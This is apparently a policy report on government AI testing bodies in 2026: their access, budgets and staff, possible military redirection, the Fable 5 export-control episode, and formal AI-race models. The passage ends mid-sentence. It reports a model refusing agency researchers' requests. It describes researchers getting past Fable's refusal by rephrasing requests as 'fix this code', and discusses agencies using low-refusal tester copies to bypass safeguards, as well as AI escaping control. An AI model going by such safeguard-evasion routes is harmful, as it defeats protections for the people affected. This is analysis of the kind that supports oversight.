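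The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a more open programme, because the benchmark is classified and the June memorandum provides for a classified annex. If the centre had given its attack software to the NSA over the summer, the public record might look the same as it does now. But American officials have leaked a great deal about AI this year, including the NSA's use of Mythos Preview and the quarrel over who runs the centre. None of those leaks has described the testers' tools or staff being used in an attack, which is modest evidence that they haven't been.

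## How much model access, compute and staff could add to a military or national project

If officials decided to use a testing body for military purposes or a national AGI project, they would gain only what they couldn't already get elsewhere. Armed forces buy models directly from the companies that make them, and governments own far bigger computers than their testers do.

### What testers see in an unreleased model

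A government tester may get a model weeks before paying customers do, with its safeguards weakened or switched off. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that finding the limits of what a model can do takes a lot of experimenting, and that testers also have to check whether a model solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

Britain's AI Security Institute also lists "privileged access" to the companies' "development approaches" among its resources, and says this helps it support their safety decisions.

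For a military planner, the most useful part of early model access is the warning it gives. If an officer learns in May what a model due for release in August can do, they have three months to strengthen networks or plan an operation. That advantage mostly disappears on release, when an agency like the NSA can run its own tests. A national AGI project would benefit more from knowing how a company trained its model, but testers can measure what a model does without seeing the training code or data. To get those, a government would probably have to hire the company's engineers or take control of the company.

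The unguarded model itself could also be useful, depending on who runs it. A developer that keeps the model on its own machines can notice odd requests and cut off access, but it can't do that if an agency holds a copy. Edwards describes the May 2026 agreements but mentions no rule on whether an agency may keep a model or use it for anything besides testing.

Developers have some protection because they take part in testing voluntarily. Hindustan Times reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the US centre for its sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. A centre that passed test models to military hackers could lose those relationships if a company found out. Some companies already sell to the Pentagon, though, and might not mind.

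### What the Pentagon gets from developers

The armed forces had access to frontier models before the US centre signed its first testing agreement in August 2024. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put such models on classified government networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, says defence and intelligence agencies have reportedly used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

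The relationship with Anthropic broke down over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought current models were too unreliable to run such weapons, and it called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws.

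Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

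Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also held that FASCSA didn't require hostile intent by the company.

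The court also relied on Anthropic's continuing influence over its model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court still thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By then, Anthropic had resolved the refusals. It has challenged the ruling, and the case was still open in mid-November.

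Seventeen former national-security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the court to reconsider. They argued that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later, and that no company could keep a promise to build safe products if a safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it excluded. They also cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos.

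The dispute shows that the Pentagon has little need for the testers in ordinary times. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, so it still had frontier models after losing Anthropic.

But the testers' access could become valuable if the company with the best hacking model refuses to let the armed forces use it for a certain operation. The testers may have a version of that model that refuses few requests. An agency that borrowed it could get around both the model's training and the company's contract. No public account describes anyone trying this, and the company could respond by withholding its next model.

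Safety testers count it as a success when a model refuses a dangerous request. In the Pentagon case, the government used a model's refusals as grounds for excluding its maker. If defence officials came to see refusals mainly as a fault, they could use the safety testers' measurements to choose the most compliant supplier, which would give developers a reason to weaken their safeguards.

### Money and computers

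The US centre has a small budget. Congress gave it "up to" $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. IFP also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the total to about $15 million. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

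For 2027 the administration asked for $28 million, up from $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats among the uses of the money, but it puts first the goal of speeding up innovation, the adoption of American AI and "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Members of the House of Representatives who wrote in support of the centre likewise called funding for NIST's AI work critically important to maintaining the country's "edge" (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

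The British institute receives £66 million a year. The government granted it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and has promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the £120 million were spread over three years, for example, the institute's annual budget would rise to £106 million.

Only a small part of such budgets goes on computing. IFP has costed a US centre able to do everything the administration has asked of it, at $84 million a year. In its model, contracts and grants add 10% to the cost of staff and overheads, and computing adds 8%. If *B* is the cost of staff and overheads, then

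total budget = *B* + 0.10*B* + 0.08*B* = 1.18*B*.

If the total is $84 million, *B* is about $71 million and computing costs about $5.7 million. If the centre spends its current $15 million in the same proportions, it has about $1 million for computing. The table compares that with other sums, converted at $1.30 to the pound. It mixes annual and one-off sums, so it shows only rough scale.

| Spending | Amount | Multiple of $1 million |
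|---|---|---|
| Computing at the US centre, using IFP's proportions | $1 million | 1 |
| Computing at a fully funded US centre | $5.7 million | 6 |
| Maximum value of one Pentagon contract with an AI company | $200 million | 200 |
| Planned British AI supercomputer | £750 million | About 1,000 |
| Computers to which the British institute has priority access | Over £1.5 billion | About 2,000 |
| The largest technology companies' yearly capital spending, using a deliberately low figure | $100 billion | 100,000 |

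At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most frontier models, $5.7 million would rent about 325 GPUs for a year. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips or more. The Pentagon can also afford its own computers. IFP puts the Pentagon's proposed 2026 budget at $831 billion, or about $95 million an hour, so a year of the centre's costs equals less than ten minutes of that budget.

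Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. The newest model the British institute tested took over the institute's hardened network at a median cost of $168, and at that price $1 million would buy almost 6,000 attempts. The testers' hardware therefore seems more dangerous than the table suggests, but an intelligence agency could easily pay for that many attempts itself.

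Safety testing alone is likely to push up testers' computing bills. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the British institute warned in July that a model's measured cyber skills depend on how much computing testers allow it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A testing body that buys more GPUs may therefore only be trying not to underestimate a threat.

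The British institute's priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing looks like an exception. That figure covers the AI Research Resource, which is a group of public machines for researchers and companies, and a larger supercomputing programme. The institute doesn't own these machines and shares them with many others. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* lists defence, alongside health, science and education, among the fields the machines should support. It also guarantees computing time for both the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Ministers could reallocate some of that time to the armed forces without involving the testers.

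Even then, they would be taking compute from a system already in heavy demand. Start-ups applied for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That would occupy about 7,600 GPUs for a year, and Isambard-AI, the public research computer in Bristol, has about 5,400. The £750 million machine in the table, part of a plan described in Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms*, would help, but it would cost less than 1% of what the largest companies spend in a year.

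The US Genesis Mission uses the supercomputers of the Energy Department's laboratories, some of which also do classified work on nuclear weapons. A government building a national AGI project would turn to those laboratories and to company data centres, so it would have little reason to care how much computing power the testers could rent.

### The people and their skills

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The US centre has less than a third of the British headcount by Transformer's count, probably a few dozen people. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person. At that rate, the $10 million from Congress would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computers. The centre has also lost staff, according to the Associated Press. Leading AI companies employ thousands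 of people and can pay much more.

Some of the testers' skills would transfer to military work almost unchanged. An agency that wants a model to break into foreign networks has to adjust the model's prompts and tools, much as o1's evaluators did. A practice network built to measure attacks can also be used to rehearse them. Testers also know how to tell whether a success was luck, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model in an operation.

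Security agencies know more than the testers about biology and nuclear weapons, and IFP expects the centre to develop tests in both fields with the Energy and Homeland Security departments.

Training a frontier model requires skills that testing gives people little chance to practice. Engineers have to choose and clean enormous amounts of data, keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and recover when some fail. A few testers learned such skills in earlier jobs. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could be useful to a national project, but mainly because of what they knew before joining the institute.

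People already move between testing bodies, companies and governments. The British institute's interim director came from GCHQ, its chief technology officer from OpenAI, and some of its policy and operations staff from the national-security community. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, later joined Anthropic, and the director whom the White House removed in April 2026 had come from Anthropic. Former testers still know how to get the most out of a model, even if its developer stops sharing models with the agency. CNA reported that the three senior officials were due to move to the White House, where they would take their knowledge to an office that sets policy.

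A shortage of money could change the centre's work without anyone leaving. IFP suggests that other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre under the Economy Act, or lend it staff at no charge. These are sensible short-term fixes. But if the Pentagon became the centre's main customer, it would choose many of the tests, and staff might spend their time testing which model works best in a military operation.

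Defence and intelligence agencies are also building their own expertise. Britain announced a separate Laboratory for AI Security Research with about £8 million of funding. The announcement, quoted by Marsh in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a "new AI arms race" and said AI could help intelligence agencies collect and analyse information. The British government's October 2026 package gave £60 million to a National Cyber Shield and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The Pentagon has long had its own AI office, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Creating new bodies for new uses is often easier than converting a testing body that companies trust because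 it is civilian.

### The likeliest route to redirection

If a government redirected its testing expertise to a military or national project, it would most likely start with what testers know about a particular model. A tester could explain to a national-security agency, in an hour's briefing, which prompts and tools made an unreleased model much better at hacking. The agency would need no staff or computers from the testing body, and the developer might never find out. Some of the general methods are already public, including the British institute's Inspect software, so the valuable knowledge is what testers learned from private tests and models without safeguards.

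Direct use of those models is less likely because it depends on the developer's continued cooperation and agencies usually have their own suppliers. Direct use becomes more plausible if one company has a large lead and refuses a military contract, which was close to the situation in 2026.

Testers' judgement could also have more influence than their small number would imply, because a minister can't read a thousand transcripts and has to rely on someone to interpret them. If a few dozen people are the government's main independent source on frontier models, their conclusions could affect which models the armed forces buy and how far behind officials believe China is.

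A national AGI project would benefit less from the testers than a cyber operation would. It would need huge amounts of computing power and engineers who can train models, and testing bodies have little of either. As in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, testers would mainly help decide when to stop, which would make the project safer more than faster.

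## What governments decided in 2026 after learning what the models could do

Between April and June 2026, American officials learned that an AI model could break into computer networks, set up a scheme for examining such models early, forced one off the market and then allowed it back. A few of their decisions that year fit the idea that officials who understand the technology tend to act with restraint. But companies supplied most of the technical findings, and officials explained several decisions without mentioning any test.

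### A hands-off government asks to see models first

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration had a "light touch" policy on AI and wanted to stop U.S. states from regulating it, according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability, did much to change that. By June, about 150 selected defenders had access to the model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

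The British institute had independent evidence by April, when Mythos Preview finished its 32-step network attack, and the US centre was testing the model too, but none of the accounts of the American decision credits either body. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response to Mythos, largely because attackers using it could threaten the global financial system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes about ten weeks of close work with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the security agencies. Much of the officials' technical advice came from the company whose model worried them.

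Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. It fits the restraint view fairly well, since officials who had wanted few rules learned of a specific danger and asked for time to look at models. The restraint was mild, because a developer can decline to hand over a model.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with a model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything "that's gonna get in the way of that lead". His AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. The final order gave the government 30 days. Breaking Defense reports that Sacks called this "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying new models.

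Neither man cited evidence that 30 days was long enough. The British institute could fit its automated and hands-on tests into the shorter period, but probably not the extra weeks it plans for models with a large jump in capability, the models that most need testing.

Sacks's reason is better than Trump's. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer facing a 90-day delay might refuse to join, leaving the government no time to test. A 30-day delay that companies accept could therefore produce more testing.

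Trump allowed less testing time than the draft did, and said he was protecting a lead over a rival. He still allowed more than there had been in April, when no order provided for a review period, so whether this was racing depends on the comparison. Even so, it is the clearest case in 2026 of an American president choosing less testing to protect a lead, and he made the choice after the government knew what Mythos could do.

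### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but with added filters to block hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

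The order stemmed from a finding by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had discovered a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a White House call on another subject, and officials sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, Nolan writes. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed the controls.

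Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi's critical commentary on the episode, quotes her description. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control.

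In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept foreigners from an ability that a Chinese company already offered them. More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

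But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and Moussouris signed the letter. The government's side of the technical argument is mostly missing. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic complained on the day of the order that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Sacks maintains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the ultimatum came without warning, but NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* relays a Politico account in which officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

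Officials may have had other motives. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Some officials were angry that Anthropic had released Fable before the government had set up the clearinghouse planned in the June order. The company had also been fighting the Pentagon for months. Sacks denied that this fight played any part, but there must be some reason the export limits applied only to Anthropic when Jassy had warned about everyone's models.

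Government testers came in late, and none of the seven officials NDTV names as joining the talks before the order is from the US centre. The centre later tested both the old safeguards and a new filter that Anthropic had trained to stop Amazon's method. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The White House had told the centre to stop publishing that same month, so Anthropic's account of their view is the only public one.

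The new filter blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. He said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable and to strengthen American leadership in AI (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Officials were most restrictive when they knew least, and they relented after two weeks of technical work. This fits the idea that expertise produces better decisions more easily than the idea that it produces restraint, since with a good tester present on 11 June, officials might not have needed the order. The episode also counts against the idea that officials in a race will always approve their own country's models, since they stopped one from a company valued at $965 billion.

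The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch. If a government test prompted the request, nobody has published it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

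The agreement that ended the Fable suspension may have longer-lasting effects than the suspension itself. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for future models. Anthropic also promised to lend technical staff to government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. A centre that can afford perhaps $1 million of computing a year would benefit, but it would also depend more on a company it is supposed to examine.

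### An American accord and British advice

On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes its purpose broadly, as addressing concerns about AI. The promised monitoring teams and outside auditors might catch a dangerous model, but the known terms don't require a company to delay one. No account traces the accord to a government test.

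On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its advice to organisations alongside the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results. Of the decisions governments made in 2026, this one has the closest public connection to a government's own tests.

The decision was also easy, because telling a company to repair its software faster doesn't slow any British AI developer or give China an advantage. Officials can act on such a finding without deciding whether they want to race. Because the institute depends on developers' goodwill, its findings are more likely to lead to advice than to an order like Lutnick's.

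### Talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. On the 25th the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the official fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed the channel. The channel doesn't limit anyone's models, but it could be useful if, say, an American company's AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, because Washington could quickly explain that the attack was not a military operation.

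CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He added that some people thought it was two years. His own testing centre had estimated the gap at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. Those figures cover only released models, and American companies may have pulled further ahead by September, so Trump could have been right. But nothing in his remarks suggests that he knew about the centre's measurements.

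Trump gave the size of the American lead as a reason not to open American AI to China. His reasoning also counts against the hope that a comfortable lead makes a government careful. A president who believes he is a year or more ahead could instead use a few months of that lead for testing or for reaching an agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

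The evidence for a firm agreement is thin. The agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

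Bessent also described it in two ways. At one point he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said no major military operation should start without a human involved. Under the second version, a general could approve an operation and let AI choose every target.

No source attributes the understanding to a test. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, supports clear limits but told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Trump and Xi may simply have shared an ordinary fear of machines starting wars, which leaders can have without reading an evaluation. Their officials would still need technical help to write rules that either side could check.

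### When danger becomes a reason to hurry

In the same CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based attacks, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Critics of testing fear this kind of argument, which uses knowledge of a danger as a reason to move faster. His claim that any such attack comes from these models is too sweeping, since CBS News had reported by 10 September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth AI hacking incident. Bessent did not say where he got his information. The US centre's finding that GLM-5.2 would help write browser attacks could support part of his case, but nobody has shown that he used it.

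The Fable order also has a competitive side. It applied to foreign nationals, so it did not imply that the model was too dangerous for Americans. Reuters connects Washington's closer oversight of new models to fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could misuse them. Keeping a capable model from a rival's spies is a form of restraint, but it also protects a country's lead. The controls were too broad to serve either purpose well. Export-control expert Jimmy Goodrich complained in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* that they barred even "Canadians and Brits" at Anthropic from research.

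The evidence on military use is weaker. Trump asked for caution with commercial models in the June order, and three days later he signed the memorandum telling security agencies to deploy AI quickly. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. No source connects the memorandum or the command to a particular test. The NSA's reported work with Mythos against foreign networks comes closest, because the ability that alarmed the Treasury would also make the model useful to the NSA. But those reports rest on unnamed sources and describe no role for government testers.

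### How much the decisions can prove

The table lists the decisions by the finding behind each one. "Link" means public evidence that the finding led to the decision.

| Decision in 2026 | Who had what finding | Effect | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early review of hacking-capable models, 2 June | Anthropic and both testing bodies: Mythos's cyber abilities | Mild limit | Fair: press accounts and Anthropic |
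| Review cut from 90 days to 30, May to June | None cited | Less time to test | None: Trump cited the lead |
| Deployment order for security agencies, 5 June | None cited | Faster military use | None |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon: a way round Fable's safeguards | Limit for 18 days | Strong, but motives disputed |
| GPT-5.6 held back, June | Unclear: "advanced capabilities" | Delay | Fair: press accounts |
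| Controls lifted, 30 June | Anthropic and the US centre: tests of safeguards | Limit removed | Fair: Lutnick cited joint analysis |
| NSA's reported use of Mythos | Anthropic: Mythos's cyber abilities | Possible offensive use | Weak: unnamed sources |
| US-China incident channel, 25 September | None cited | No limit on models | None |
| Voluntary accord, 29 September | None cited | Company controls | None |
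| Human control of military AI, November | None cited | Limit on use, if kept | None |
| British security advice, 1 December | British institute: Zero Energy results | Stronger defences | Strong: published together |

The three decisions that held back American models are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the same administration made them all in June and at least two concern hacking. There might have been fewer such decisions if Bessent had been less worried about banks. Nobody knows how the administration would respond to a model that could help design a pathogen or evade its developer's control.

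Secrecy also means that a count of known decisions will tend to overstate restraint and understate offensive use. Millions of people notice within hours when a government takes a popular model off the market, but the public may never find out that an intelligence agency has adopted the same model for an operation. Leaks correct for this only a little, because officials and companies leak what suits them, as the two accounts of the Fable ultimatum suggest.

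The record shows that alarming information can lead a government to obstruct its own leading companies, even while its president talks about winning. It doesn't establish that this is the usual response or that testers cause it. In the best-documented case, officials responded faster to a chief executive's phone call than to any evaluation.

Every American limit on a model in 2026 also concerned who could use it after it was built. No decision in the table required a company to stop training a more capable model, so none would have prevented a model from escaping control during training or internal use.

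## Whether knowing more slows or speeds a race in formal models

Officials can learn from a government test how close a rival is and how dangerous the technology is. In mathematical models of technology races, players usually take more risks when they learn that a rival is close. They can have a reason to stop if they learn that everyone faces the same danger, as long as each expects the other to stop too.

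The players in these models are teams, companies or states, and each makes the choice with the best expected result for itself, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player would do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be very bad for every player, as when both countries race in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing to the Precipice

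*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

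A team gets 1 point for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. They defend this assumption by arguing that AI developers know their resources but have little idea how hard the problem is. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, each team knows everyone's.

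For two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are short formulas, each capped at 1:

- no information: µ / 2*e*
- private information: *c* / (1 + *e*), where *c* is the team's own capability
- public information: *D* / *e* for the leader, where *D* is its lead in capability

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | No information | Private | Public |
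|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on precautions.

With private information, only a weak team has reason to gamble, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. With public information, a strong team will also gamble if its rival is just behind. As µ grows, close contests become rarer, but contests between two weak teams become rarer much faster, so public information eventually becomes more dangerous than private information.

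In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having no information about capabilities is never more dangerous than having some, but public information is sometimes safer than private information, as the third row shows. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the more teams know about capabilities, the greater the danger. A government can't return to the no-information case by closing its testing body, because developers would still know a good deal about their own models.

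### Close rivals and distant ones

The public case with two teams is simple enough to derive. Say the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*.

1. The follower has to make up the gap by skimping, so it can win only with a safety level below *s* − *D*.
2. If it wins that way, its expected payoff is just under *s* − *D*.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Undercutting therefore gains it nothing if *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

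The leader chooses the most safety it can have without tempting the follower to undercut it, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a limiting case of a broader model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and add that the follower's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. At that level of safety, the follower's score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

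If *e* = 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its safety below 0.4, and it already expects a payoff of 0.4 from letting the leader win. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If both sides believed the lead was 0.1 and a published test shows that it is 0.4, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%. If they believed it was 0.4 and the test shows 0.1, the chance rises from 20% to 80%. An accurate test can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the rival turns out to be closer or further away than people thought.

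Nobody can convert a lag in months into *D*, but the direction of the effect is easy to apply. The US centre's estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags should have calmed an official who expected the smaller gap that DeepSeek's own results implied, and alarmed a president who thought the US lead was much longer.

The calming half of this prediction is harder to believe than the alarming half. A leader in the model uses its lead for safety because the model allows no other use for it. But President Trump, who believed in September 2026 that he had a large lead, gave it as a reason not to slow down.

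There is some experimental support for the worry that knowing more speeds a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices depended partly on their taste for risk, but also on how they responded to their opponent and on fear of falling behind. However, an unsafe choice raised only the chooser's own risk of a setback, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a mistake would hurt both sides.

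A wider gap between rivals doesn't always make a race safer either. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. But when hostility is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work.

### Races that luck can decide

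In *Racing to the Precipice* the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. Two states again have random capabilities and choose how much safety to give up, and a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

P = exp(*mkᵢ*) / (exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)).

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

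When states have no information or only private information, more decisive races are riskier, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. With public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided by chance.

Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on *m*, which sets how decisive the race is. In the plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck could easily decide the race, rivals who know they are close gain little by skimping on safety, and rivals who know they are far apart compete less. In a very decisive race, learning that they are close makes rivals compete much harder, which outweighs the reduced competition between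 distant rivals.

So whether American officials should want both countries' capabilities to be public depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that are confident of rapid progress probably believe *m* is high. If so, testers could make the race more dangerous without comparing any two countries. If several years of evaluations showed that more computing power reliably produces a better model, officials would have less reason to think luck will decide the outcome.

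Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the losing state can cause accidents. This version fits AI better than the basic one, since a laboratory in second place could lose control of an AI system during training. Each state takes fewer precautions in this version because its own precautions no longer fully determine how safe the world is. In the no-information case with enmity at 0.9, each state chooses only 55% as much safety when the winner's and loser's safety count equally as it would if only the winner's counted (assuming neither amount reaches the cap).

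They chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases fit the theory but don't test it. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, a close second, hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, had six bombs by 1990 and set off no race, but it is a stretch to treat it as a close competitor of the superpowers. They use the missile gap as an example of a state wrongly believing it was behind and taking more risks.

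### When the news is about the danger

The players in these models already know how dangerous the technology is. Armstrong's teams know that a safety level of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and they accept that risk. So the finding that information can raise the risk applies to information about capability, and doesn't cover a test that shows officials a danger they had underestimated.

The model can be stretched to cover such a test, because enmity is really a ratio:

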